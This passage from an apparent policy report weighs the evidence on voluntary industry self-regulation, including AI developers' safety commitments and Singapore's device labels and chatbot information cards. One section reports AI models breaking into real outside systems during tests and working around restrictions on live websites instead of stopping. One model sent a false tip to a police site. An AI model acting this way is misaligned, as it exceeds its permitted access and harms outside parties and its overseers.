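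That figure is uncertain. In an earlier version of the study, which covered 2,735 plants, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no average effect on pollution per employee in most of their calculations and an increase of 7–9% in several others. It is fairly safe to conclude that Responsible Care did not reduce its members' pollution in those years, but whether it increased it depends on the method.

By 2002 the industry had introduced a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, and in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, independent certification became mandatory for all participants. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024) reports that nearly 1,200 member facilities now undergo third-party audits. It also reports that members' sulphur oxide emissions have fallen by 45% since 2017,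 while their emissions of hazardous air pollutants have risen by 2%. It doesn't compare either change with emissions from non-members, so the figures can't show what effect the audits had.

### ISO 14001 and the 33/50 programme

ISO 14001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) launched in 1996, produced a more encouraging result. A factory that adopts the standard must review its environmental practices, make a plan, assign responsibilities and correct problems. It can declare its own compliance, but ISO strongly encourages certification by an outside auditor, and certified factories face an audit every year. Setting up the system and having it audited cost between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per factory.

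Potoski and Prakash studied 3,709 American facilities, of which 151 had certification by the end of 2001. They measured the share of 2000 and 2001 that each one spent in breach of clean air rules. To correct for self-selection, they first estimated how likely each facility was to join, using its size, emissions and earlier record with inspectors. They estimated that certification reduced the share of time in breach by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year.

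The raw difference was much smaller, at about four days a year. Certified facilities were in breach 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%. The larger estimate implies that the certified facilities would have been in breach about 19% of the time if they hadn't joined. This is possible, since facilities with patchy records were more likely to join, but it means most of the estimated benefit comes from the statistical correction. Some facilities may also have gained certification partway through the two years. Potoski and Prakash add that they had no data on other voluntary programmes the facilities might have joined.

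Prakash and Potoski's study measured obedience to existing law, so it shows that a voluntary standard can help firms follow binding rules, but not what the standard would do where no such rules exist. *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, their later book, concludes that members also pollute less on average.

The evidence on the EPA's 33/50 programme is more divided. In 1991 the agency wrote to the heads of thousands of companies and asked them to help cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies agreed. They didn't have to accept a numerical target of their own, and they could drop out without penalty. Participants received favourable publicity, technical information and certificates. According to the EPA, the country reached the 50% goal in 1994, a year early.

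*Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011) examined 2,034 facilities belonging to 197 companies, all of which had joined. Some of the facilities had made their own commitments and others hadn't. Emissions fell, but the commitments made no detectable difference. If joining led a company to clean up all its facilities equally, comparing them would not reveal that effect.

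Other researchers have found reductions in emissions. Vidovic and Khanna mention a study by Bi and Khanna that also included the facilities of companies outside the programme and linked participation to lower emissions. Innes and Sam (2008) found that the EPA paid less attention to firms that joined, that firms joined partly because they hoped for this, and that pollution fell as a result. If they are right, 33/50 worked partly because firms wanted to avoid inspections, although it was formally voluntary.

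### EMAS, a voluntary scheme run by a regional body

The EU's Eco-Management and Audit Scheme (EMAS) is the closest parallel to an ASEAN framework, since a regional body designed it and firms can choose whether to join. It has been open to companies since 1995 and is much stricter than any of the AI toolkits. An outside auditor inspects the site and reviews its environmental impact. The firm then sets its own targets and publishes an annual report that an auditor must validate. Auditors inspect the site again every three years.

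Several auditors told Kube and colleagues that a firm can miss a target and stay in the scheme if it has a plausible explanation. Breaking environmental law, however, invalidates the registration.

Membership has been lower than the EU hoped. The European Commission's *Fitness Check* (2017) cites a projection of 23,000 registered sites within five years of the scheme's last major revision, which took effect in 2010. The projection assumed that every country would do as well as the best ones. In May 2026, the scheme had 20,458 sites belonging to 4,450 organisations, according to the European Commission's *EMAS* (2026).

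EMAS registration has grown quickly in Germany. The EMAS Register's *EMAS in Numbers* reports 2,226 German sites at the end of 2018, and the German environment agency's *Indicator* reports 5,510 in 2025, already above the national target of 5,000 for 2030. One reason to join is that German law exempts registered firms from some energy, water and waste rules.

Kube and colleagues (2019) combined matching with difference-in-differences, using official data on German manufacturers. They found weak evidence that firms which joined in the early years cut their carbon dioxide emissions per unit of output by about 9%. They found no significant reduction for later joiners. Members also didn't invest significantly more in environmental protection or use significantly more renewable energy.

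The firms may have improved in areas the data did not cover, such as waste or water pollution. Some firms in the comparison group probably had ISO 14001 certification, so the study mostly tests whether EMAS adds anything to that cheaper scheme. In 2017 Germany had about 1,200 EMAS organisations and about 8,000 ISO 14001 certificates.

The European Commission acknowledges in its 2017 review that stricter requirements deter firms from joining, although they also make a scheme more credible. It says in a summary of the review that it lacked the data to quantify the impact of EMAS. After more than twenty years of audited public reports, the EU therefore had no reliable total of what EMAS had achieved, partly because there was no agreed method for comparing one organisation's performance with another's.

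### Why the results differ

| Scheme | Outside check | Penalty for failing | Estimated effect of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2002 | None | Expulsion, which the association had not used by 2000 | No reduction in pollution, possibly an increase |
| ISO 14001 | Yearly audit | No clear penalty | About 25 fewer days a year in breach of clean air rules |
| 33/50 | None specific to the programme | None | Studies disagree |
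| EMAS | Yearly validation and regular inspections | Loss of registration for breaking environmental law | Weak evidence of a 9% cut in carbon intensity for early joiners, none for later ones |

Outside audits are the most obvious difference between Responsible Care and ISO 14001. Managers and regulators repeatedly told Potoski and Prakash that the audits discouraged firms from shirking. But EMAS has audits too, and its results are weak. An auditor who checks that a firm has a management system and has chosen some targets may approve a system that changes very little. Similarly, an accredited AI tester could confirm that a bank had followed a Starter Kit correctly even if the bank had set a lenient threshold.

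The power to expel members matters only if someone is willing to use it. A trade association depends on its members for money and support, and American competition law often limits how far it can punish them. King and Lenox therefore suggest that well-informed outsiders may need to impose penalties.

They contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators police one another. The Institute had fewer members and the backing of a powerful regulator. It twice gave its own assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. There, self-regulation clearly led to the most costly kind of constraint, but it needed a public authority that could close the plant.

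The threat of regulation doesn't guarantee that a voluntary programme will work, however. American metal finishers joined one while facing such a threat, much as European carmakers later made promises in order to avoid a law. Kube and colleagues summarise Brouhle's (2009) study of the metal finishers as finding "little, if any, additional emissions reductions".

Public emissions data can't explain why one American programme did better than another, because the same reporting law applied to the members of all of them. But the data did let outsiders discover that Responsible Care wasn't working, which may have helped to improve it. According to a federal government report that King cites in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, his research with Lenox directly helped the programme to fulfil its promise. No such database exists for firms that use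 AI testing frameworks or for developers that have made safety promises, so an equally ineffective AI scheme could continue for years without anyone being able to show that it wasn't working.

### Whether schemes spread know-how

Supporters can argue that these averages leave out the main benefit. A scheme may spread useful knowledge through manuals, workshops and contacts between engineers, and non-members can learn from it too. If a scheme's free manual had caused the 1-point improvement in both groups in the earlier example, difference-in-differences would still give an effect of zero. The same problem would affect a comparison of AI Verify Foundation members with other companies, since anyone can use the free toolkits.

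King and Lenox tested this idea by checking whether the whole chemical industry improved faster after Responsible Care began. It did, but only the non-members sped up, while members continued at about their previous rate. If the workshops had caused the faster improvement, the firms that attended them should have sped up at least as much as those that stayed away. King and Lenox suggest that campaigners and the public may have turned their attention to firms outside the programme. Non-members were also smaller on average, so an unrelated change that mattered more to small firms could explain the result.

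It is also somewhat unclear which firms learn from joining a scheme. King and Lenox cite a study of 16 facilities in which Responsible Care had the most influence on firms that already had an environmental programme. In an earlier version of their paper, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that a small group of plants reduced their pollution per employee because of Responsible Care, but a much larger group increased it.

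Know-how should help more when the firm gains from using it. Neighbours bear much of the harm from a factory's emissions, but a serious accident is also very expensive for the factory. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* examined accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital, and its findings on Responsible Care were more favourable than those on pollution.

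Potoski and Prakash suggest that a management system helps firms that break rules out of ignorance, while outside audits deal with firms that break them deliberately. CREX, the start-up that didn't know where to begin with AI risks, had the kind of problem that a free guide can solve. A guide is much less likely to change the plans of a developer that already knows about a fault and would lose money by delaying the launch.

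## What AI developers have done with their voluntary promises

Since 2023, the companies that build advanced AI have made three main sets of voluntary promises: to the White House, at a government summit in Seoul, and under a code of conduct from the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies. No regional body like ASEAN wrote any of them, but they show how developers treat promises that carry no penalty. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compares six ways of governing AI and describes voluntary commitments as the one actually operating for the most capable systems, but also the most weakly designed of the six.

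### The White House commitments

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what all 16 companies had done. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models before release. A company got a point only if it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024. Leaks, news reports and outside analysis didn't count. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-question pairs. They agreed on 363 (about 76%), and the whole team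 settled the rest by discussion.

The average score was 53%, or 16 points out of 30. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%. Scores also varied greatly between commitments:

| Commitment | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 7 | 64% |
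| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Red-team models | 3 | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 2 | 34% |
| Keep model weights secure | 3 | 17% or 23% |

The study gives two average scores for securing model weights because it counts Palantir as zero in the summary and as 100% in the detailed scores. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero. This gap is serious because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

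The highest average is less impressive than it looks, partly because Wang and colleagues gave eight companies that made no audio or image models full credit for marking the output of such models. Each of the eight started with 4 points out of 30, as many as Apple earned in total. The only questions on which all 16 companies scored were whether they described their models' capabilities, which helps to sell them, and whether they belonged to a forum for sharing information. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

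A company can score low without having broken its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Apple or Meta could have guarded its model weights well and still scored zero. The scores can also be too generous. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

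The study also can't show whether the promises changed what companies did, because it has no scores from before July 2023 and no comparison with companies that didn't sign. Part of the search for evidence went back to the start of 2023, so some of the conduct that earned points may predate the promises. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, although both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect self-selection, meaning that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better.

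None of the 30 questions covers whether a company delayed, withheld or altered a release because of a test. Most of the evidence is therefore about disclosures and tests, the second and third events on the ladder of effects. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did to fulfil a promise, perhaps six months after making it. Such reports should help show whether the promise changed what the companies did.

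### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Four more have joined since, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a study by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it will test for severe risks, what level of risk it considers intolerable and how it will stay below that level. The UK government, which announced the commitments, said the companies would also "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not reduce the risk enough.

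The companies promised to withhold a release if the remaining risk was too high. This is the most costly of the steps this report compares, and none of the ASEAN guides includes it. But each company decides when the promise applies, because the text reproduced in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* lets it set its own thresholds and assess whether the remaining risk is below them. A bank using one of Singapore's Starter Kits has much the same freedom.

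The companies had until an early 2025 summit in France to publish their frameworks. In the month of the summit, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found that most of the original 16 had missed at least part of the promise. *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), a press release carried in Journal of Cyber Policy, names Meta, Mistral and xAI among them. By the end of 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

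*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that all three Chinese signatories were among those six. By June 2026, neither Zhipu (now Z.ai) nor France's Mistral had published a framework.

The summit did not cause all 12 frameworks, because Anthropic published its own in September 2023, eight months earlier. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within a few months. The deadline is a more plausible cause for companies such as Amazon and Meta, which published later, but pressure from customers or the threat of a law could also have led them to publish.

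Outsiders cannot tell much about what a company will do from the fact that it has published a framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard does not fully explain the low scores.

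All 12 companies scored below 25% on stating, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk they would accept. They used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them. This undermines the promise not to deploy, because nobody outside the company can tell when it should take effect. The companies also tended to write that they "may" take important steps, such as pausing development, and seldom said who would make the final decision.

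Stelling and colleagues judged documents, but a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues that outside reviewers should check whether companies follow their own rules, because it is often unclear whether they do. Anthropic and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, have committed to such reviews. In Stelling and colleagues' scoring, Anthropic's commitment covered whether the company followed its procedures but not whether its safeguards worked.

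### Promises that companies rewrote

A company can change its safety framework whenever it likes. In February 2025, xAI promised to have outside experts test its safeguards and to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases. In its August version it dropped the promise of outside testing and wrote only that it "may notify" the authorities. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes.

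Anthropic made the most widely discussed change. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into levels of danger and promised stricter safeguards at each level. Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that the promise to pause covered both development and deployment. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy and removed the promise to pause unilaterally, explaining its reasons at length.

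Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove that they would help someone make a weapon. Second, governments had done less about AI safety than the company had hoped. Third, one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that it was not yet possible to protect a model against the most capable state hackers.

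Competition also mattered. An Anthropic executive told TIME, as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The argument has some force, since a careful company that pauses may lose customers to a careless one. But it applies to almost any promise that puts a company at a competitive disadvantage, so a promise that depends on what competitors do will tend to fail when it is most needed. Anthropic rewrote the policy before its models reached the higher levels, where the old promise would have been hardest to keep.

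The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Anthropic replies that it could have kept its policy's old structure by defining the higher safeguards so loosely that they were easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also publishes reports on its models' risks every three to six months and must have outsiders review them in certain circumstances.

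If Anthropic's account is right, the old policy constrained the company in one way. To comply with it, Anthropic built filters that block dangerous requests and answers about biological and chemical weapons, and it put the stricter safeguards into use in May 2025. Anthropic is judging its own policy, and it might have built the filters anyway. But it names a specific rule and a specific product change, and most evidence on voluntary frameworks is less specific.

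The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine developers on evidence up to June 2026, reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors' actions. If several developers have such clauses, each can relax its safeguards because another has done so, without having to decide that lower standards are safe.

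The experts gave no company an overall grade above C+. The grades are partly a matter of opinion and depend partly on whether a company answered the institute's survey and endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence. The record of which companies signed and published is more reliable.

### The Hiroshima code

In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a code of conduct with 11 commitments for organisations developing advanced AI. Companies can fill in a questionnaire about their practices, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes their answers in full. They did not sign the code the way they signed the Seoul commitments.

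The OECD opened the reporting system for the G7's Hiroshima AI code on 7 February 2025 and set 15 April as the deadline for the first round. Thirteen companies had promised to take part, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese firms, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. The first round produced 19 reports, according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*. Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's policy observatory, counts 24 by late 2025.

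These reports are disclosures, and an organisation can submit one without testing a model. The OECD says that taking part is neither an endorsement nor proof of compliance with other frameworks. Organisations describe their practices in their own words, which makes the reports difficult to compare. Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025) says that the OECD analysed the reports in September 2025 and found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate their systems. That finding relies on what the organisations chose to report, and they may already have been making those improvements.

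In June 2026 the OECD launched a shorter version of the questionnaire, which OECD (2026) says should help small and medium-sized firms in particular. The shorter version could raise the number of reports considerably without adding any from the missing developers of advanced AI. Meta, xAI and Mistral, all based in G7 countries, had not reported by June.

The table combines the institute's evidence on the nine developers with the changes to xAI's framework that Stelling and colleagues traced.

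| Developer | Seoul framework | Hiroshima report | Change to earlier promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published | Yes | Removed its promise to pause alone |
| OpenAI | Published | Yes | Can adjust requirements if competitors act differently |
| Google DeepMind | Published | Yes | Effectively dropped its promise to pause |
| Meta | Published | No | Weakened its promise to pause |
| xAI | Published | No | Dropped its promise of outside tests of safeguards |
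| Mistral | Signed, not published | No | No framework to change |
| Z.ai | Signed, not published | No | No framework to change |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not signed | No | No framework to change |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | No | No framework to change |

By 2026, publication was becoming less voluntary because the EU's code of practice and several American state laws called for similar documents from large developers.

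### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

The clearest case of a developer withholding an advanced model came on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale. The model had found thousands of serious weaknesses in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to a limited group of organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Cisco and Microsoft, so they could look for weaknesses in their own products. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reports the company's warning that a wider release might lead to cyberattacks before software makers had tested their defences.

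Anthropic gave up general sales of its most capable model, Claude Mythos, by restricting it to security researchers. The independent software developer Simon Willison wrote that the restriction sounded necessary to him (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*).

*Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic as stating that its decision to withhold the model from general release did not "stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The written rules of this voluntary policy would therefore have allowed the release. One reading is that the policy failed, since Anthropic itself thought the model too dangerous to sell. A participant in the discussion offers a milder reading, that the policy dealt with other kinds of danger and Anthropic sensibly used its judgement about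 this one.

The most direct explanation is the danger Anthropic had seen in its tests. Anthropic also stood to benefit, because a wave of attacks using its model could have brought lawsuits and new regulation, and several of the companies it was helping were potential customers. The policy may have helped indirectly by getting the company used to testing models thoroughly before release, but it did not determine what Anthropic did with the results.

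*Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos*, another LessWrong post, argues that the company published its discussion of the model's risks too late under the policy's own rules, because some partners had access well before 7 April. The claim depends on whether that early access counted as a "public deployment". The policy is voluntary, so Anthropic both writes the rule and decides what its terms mean.

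In June, Anthropic released a newer model in two forms. Anthropic describes Fable 5 as a version for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5 as a version without those safeguards for a few trusted partners. The delay had therefore led to a safer general product. Within days, however, the US Commerce Department ordered Fable 5's suspension on national security grounds, according to the Future of Life Institute. The government evidently judged the risk differently from Anthropic, and it had the legal power to act.

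### Break-ins during testing and the October suspension

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide their actions.

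CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) describe break-ins similar to those involving Anthropic. Meta and Google confirmed these incidents. OpenAI had already disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face.

All four companies had made the White House and Seoul commitments and published safety frameworks. Those promises deal mainly with what a company checks before it releases a model. In these incidents, the testing itself caused the harm, so even a perfect release decision would have come too late. Before the incidents became public, the institute's experts had found that developers paid too little attention to the risks of using models internally, and that OpenAI completed outside testing only after a period of broad internal use.

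On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In one case it sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting this "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

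Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, a substantial step because it included those that had not gone wrong. Its own investigation was the immediate trigger, but by then the company had also had months of bad publicity, and further break-ins could have exposed it to legal claims. It is therefore hard to say how much of the decision came from concern about safety.

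No regional framework required Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview or take its evaluations offline. The October suspension changed how Anthropic tests its models but did not change its products, so it would not count as a constraint on release even if a framework had prompted it. It may also make some tests less informative, because customers' agents use the live internet, and a model may behave differently there than in an offline copy.

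## Labels, certificates and penalties for false claims

In October 2026, after months of bad publicity, Anthropic decided to restrict its tests. Governments can also use publicity deliberately, by letting companies put a mark on products that pass a test. If buyers prefer products with the mark, sellers without it lose business, and some will improve their products to get it.

Suppose a mark would bring any maker of home cameras $50,000 in extra profit, and the test costs $10,000. One maker's cameras are already secure, so it pays for the test and gets the mark without changing anything. A second needs $30,000 of repairs and makes them, because it still gains $10,000. A third needs $80,000 of repairs and doesn't apply. The mark has constrained only the second maker, although it helps buyers avoid the third.

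This depends on buyers noticing the mark. If so few of them care that the mark brings in only $5,000, even the maker with secure cameras won't pay for the test. The mark also has to separate good products from bad ones. If the test is so easy that the third maker can pass without repairs, buyers learn nothing from the mark.

Finally, faking the mark must be unprofitable. If the third maker could gain $50,000 by printing the mark on its boxes without permission, and had a 10% chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to exceed $500,000 for the fraud to lose money on average.

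### Singapore's label for connected devices

Since October 2020, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) has run the Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme, which labels household devices that connect to the internet. The scheme first covered Wi-Fi routers and smart-home hubs, and in January 2021 CSA extended it to all such devices, including cameras, door locks and lights. CSA's *CLS(IoT) Scheme Specifications* (2025) sets out the scheme's four levels, and its *CLS(IoT) Updates* (2025) lists the fees.

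| Level | What the maker must show | What the laboratory does | Application fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No universal default password, a way to report weaknesses, and software updates | Reviews the maker's declaration and evidence | S$57 |
| 2 | All mandatory requirements of a European standard for connected devices | Reviews the maker's declaration and evidence | S$142 |
| 3 | The Level 2 requirements and eight practices for secure development | Also scans the software for known weaknesses and malware | S$633 |
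| 4 | The Level 3 requirements and resistance to common attacks | Also attacks the device | S$2,347 |

The two lower levels don't require outside testing of the device, and until April 2025 a maker could apply without a laboratory's review. At Level 4, a laboratory must spend at least four days on attacks of its own design, and the device passes only if it finds no critical or significant weakness. CSA cautions that a pass doesn't mean the device can resist every attack.

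The scheme is stricter than Singapore's AI toolkits in that CSA sets the passing mark and decides who gets the label, whereas a bank that uses a Starter Kit usually makes both decisions itself.

The scheme also requires makers to fix any genuine software error that a Level 3 scan finds. The laboratory must then scan again and describe the repair in its report to CSA. CSA could use these reports to count the faults that makers fixed to get a label, whereas accrediting AI testers creates no record of repairs.

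A small increase in sales would cover the application fees. A maker that earns S$10 on each device needs six extra sales to pay for a Level 1 application and 235 for Level 4, though it must also pay for the laboratory's work and any repairs.

Few makers went beyond the basic level at first. Of the 176 labels that CSA had issued by July 2022, Atlantic Council (2022) counts 148 at Level 1, 16 at Level 2 and 10 at Level 4. Many of the labels were for routers, for which Level 1 was already compulsory, so the total overstates how many makers chose to take part.

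Some makers thought the higher levels would help them sell. ASUS (2022) advertised Level 4 labels for four routers and a mesh Wi-Fi system in May 2022, which suggests that it held about half of all Level 4 labels that summer. The advertisement doesn't show whether ASUS made these products more secure to get the labels or whether they could already pass.

By mid-February 2026, 870 products had a label, according to MDDI's *Government to Raise Cybersecurity Labelling Requirements for Residential Routers* (2026). That is almost five times the 2022 figure. But the growth could come from buyers looking for labels, from makers hoping that buyers will look for them, or from the rule that makes labels compulsory for routers. Sales figures for similar devices with and without labels would be better evidence of whether labels affect what people buy.

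### Recognition in other countries

A label is more useful to a maker if other countries recognise it. CSA's *About Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT* describes agreements with three governments. Finland has recognised Singapore's labels since 2021, but only from Level 3 up, because Finland's own label requires testing by an independent laboratory. South Korea also starts at Level 3. Germany starts at Level 2, where the maker's declaration is enough, so none of the three recognises Level 1.

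The agreements work in both directions. A device with the Finnish label counts as meeting Level 3 in Singapore, and its maker pays S$51 for the Singapore label without repeating the tests. The agreements give makers a reason to choose a harder test than Singapore's market alone might reward. They also show how a small country can influence foreign manufacturers it cannot punish, if larger markets accept its results.

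ASEAN members could accept one another's AI test results. They would first need to agree on what a result means, and Singapore's proposed international standard for AI testing might help them do so. Labelling for connected devices is further along. iTeh Standards' *Cybersecurity labelling framework for consumer IoT* describes an international standard that covers how to compare labels from different countries and when to revoke them.

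### From a voluntary label to a compulsory minimum

Singapore made its label mandatory for routers before publicity had much time to work. Five days after CSA launched the label, IMDA published security specifications for new home routers, and any router that met them qualified for Level 1. Level 1 was mandatory by July 2022. In March 2026 the government announced that it would raise the minimum to Level 2, and it expects the new rule to take effect by the end of 2027.

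MDDI explains that Level 1 does not protect well enough against attacks on encryption, authentication and data storage. In 2025, Singapore took part in a global operation that found that attackers had infected more than 2,700 devices in the country, including routers. Attackers can use such devices together to overwhelm websites.

People harmed through an infected router did not choose it, and its owner may never notice the infection and so has little reason to pay more for a secure one. Labels are weakest against harm to people other than the buyer, and the same applies to AI. A customer might avoid a chatbot that leaks conversations, but a label gives that customer much less reason to avoid a model that helps strangers break into computers.

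The UK also moved from voluntary guidance to law. In 2018 the government published a code of practice with 13 guidelines for makers of connected devices. By October 2020 it had decided to make some requirements compulsory, as IoT Australia's *Singapore launches security labelling for consumer IoT devices* (2020) noted. Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act in 2022, and its security rules took effect in April 2024. A company that breaks them can be fined up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

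Only a small part of the code became binding. The rules ban universal default passwords and require makers to explain how to report a weakness and how long they will provide security updates. They don't set a minimum period for updates, so a maker can comply by stating a very short one. But unlike a label, the ban on default passwords protects buyers who have never heard of the law.

The European Union's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 created a voluntary certification system. Each certificate has one of three levels of assurance (basic, substantial or high), and a maker may assess its own product only at the basic level. The EU adopted the first scheme under the Act in 2024. That year it also passed the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets minimum security requirements for most connected products sold in the EU. The main duties are due to apply from December 2027.

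Singapore, the UK and the EU all added a compulsory minimum. In Singapore and the EU, a company can still use a voluntary label or certificate to show that it exceeds that minimum.

### An information card for chatbots

On 20 July 2026, IMDA applied the idea of a label to AI. IMDA's *Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots* asks deployers to publish an information card for any chatbot that customers or the public can use. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, compared the card to a medicine label, according to The Straits Times' *New transparency guidelines for GenAI chatbots*. It should tell users:

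- what the chatbot can and cannot do;
- how reliable and safe it is;
- how the company uses and protects their data;
- how to report a problem.

IMDA encourages at least one concrete statement on each subject, such as a warning that the chatbot can make factual errors and that users should check its answers before an important decision. "We take safety seriously" would not be concrete enough. Users should also see a short safety statement and a link to the card when they first open the chatbot.

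Unlike the cybersecurity label, the card isn't reviewed by a laboratory or awarded by an agency. It has no levels or passing mark. IMDA suggests that deployers explain how they know their safeguards work, but they can do so in words, without publishing scores. A deployer that buys its model from another company doesn't have to vouch for safety tests it cannot verify.

A dangerous chatbot could therefore have an excellent card. Suppose one bank reports that its chatbot gave unsafe answers to 2% of 5,000 test prompts, and another says only that it tests regularly. The second bank's chatbot may be much worse, but customers could easily prefer it because only the first bank disclosed failures.

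Chatbots are easier to compare on questions with a plain answer, such as whether the company trains its models on users' conversations. A parent or a lawyer could reject a chatbot for that practice alone. If enough of them did, the company might change its policy, so the card could plausibly constrain how companies handle data even if it did little to improve accuracy.

It is too early to see such an effect. Xinhua's *Singapore encourages AI chatbot providers to display plain-language "info cards"* (2026) names Google, Meta, DBS, OCBC, Singapore Airlines and Synapxe, a health technology company, among the organisations that told IMDA they intended to use the guidelines "as a reference" over the next 12 months. A company could do this without publishing a card, but The Straits Times reported that these companies would roll out their own.

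Marketing-Interactive's *IMDA rolls out transparency guidelines for GenAI chatbots* reports that public bodies, including the National Library Board, also plan to refer to the guidelines. IMDA thanks OpenAI and Microsoft for their help with the document, but neither is named among the companies that intend to use it.

Some deployers already tell users part of what the card would contain. DBS tells customers that they are talking to an AI service and offers them a human instead, according to the Singapore newspaper Tabla. The bank also welcomed the guidelines' flexibility. For companies like DBS, a card may mostly gather existing information in one place. That could still help users by addressing Teo's complaint that companies scatter such information across several documents.

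Goh (2026), in *Singapore taking first steps on 'nutrition label' for AI apps*, reported in June that Singapore would launch the label as a voluntary scheme and engage with other ASEAN members.

### When a false claim breaks the law

IMDA hopes the public will hold deployers to what they write on their cards, and public authorities can sometimes do so too. In many countries, a company breaks consumer law if it lies about having joined a voluntary scheme.

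In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Under its long-standing test, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to show that the company intended to deceive anyone.

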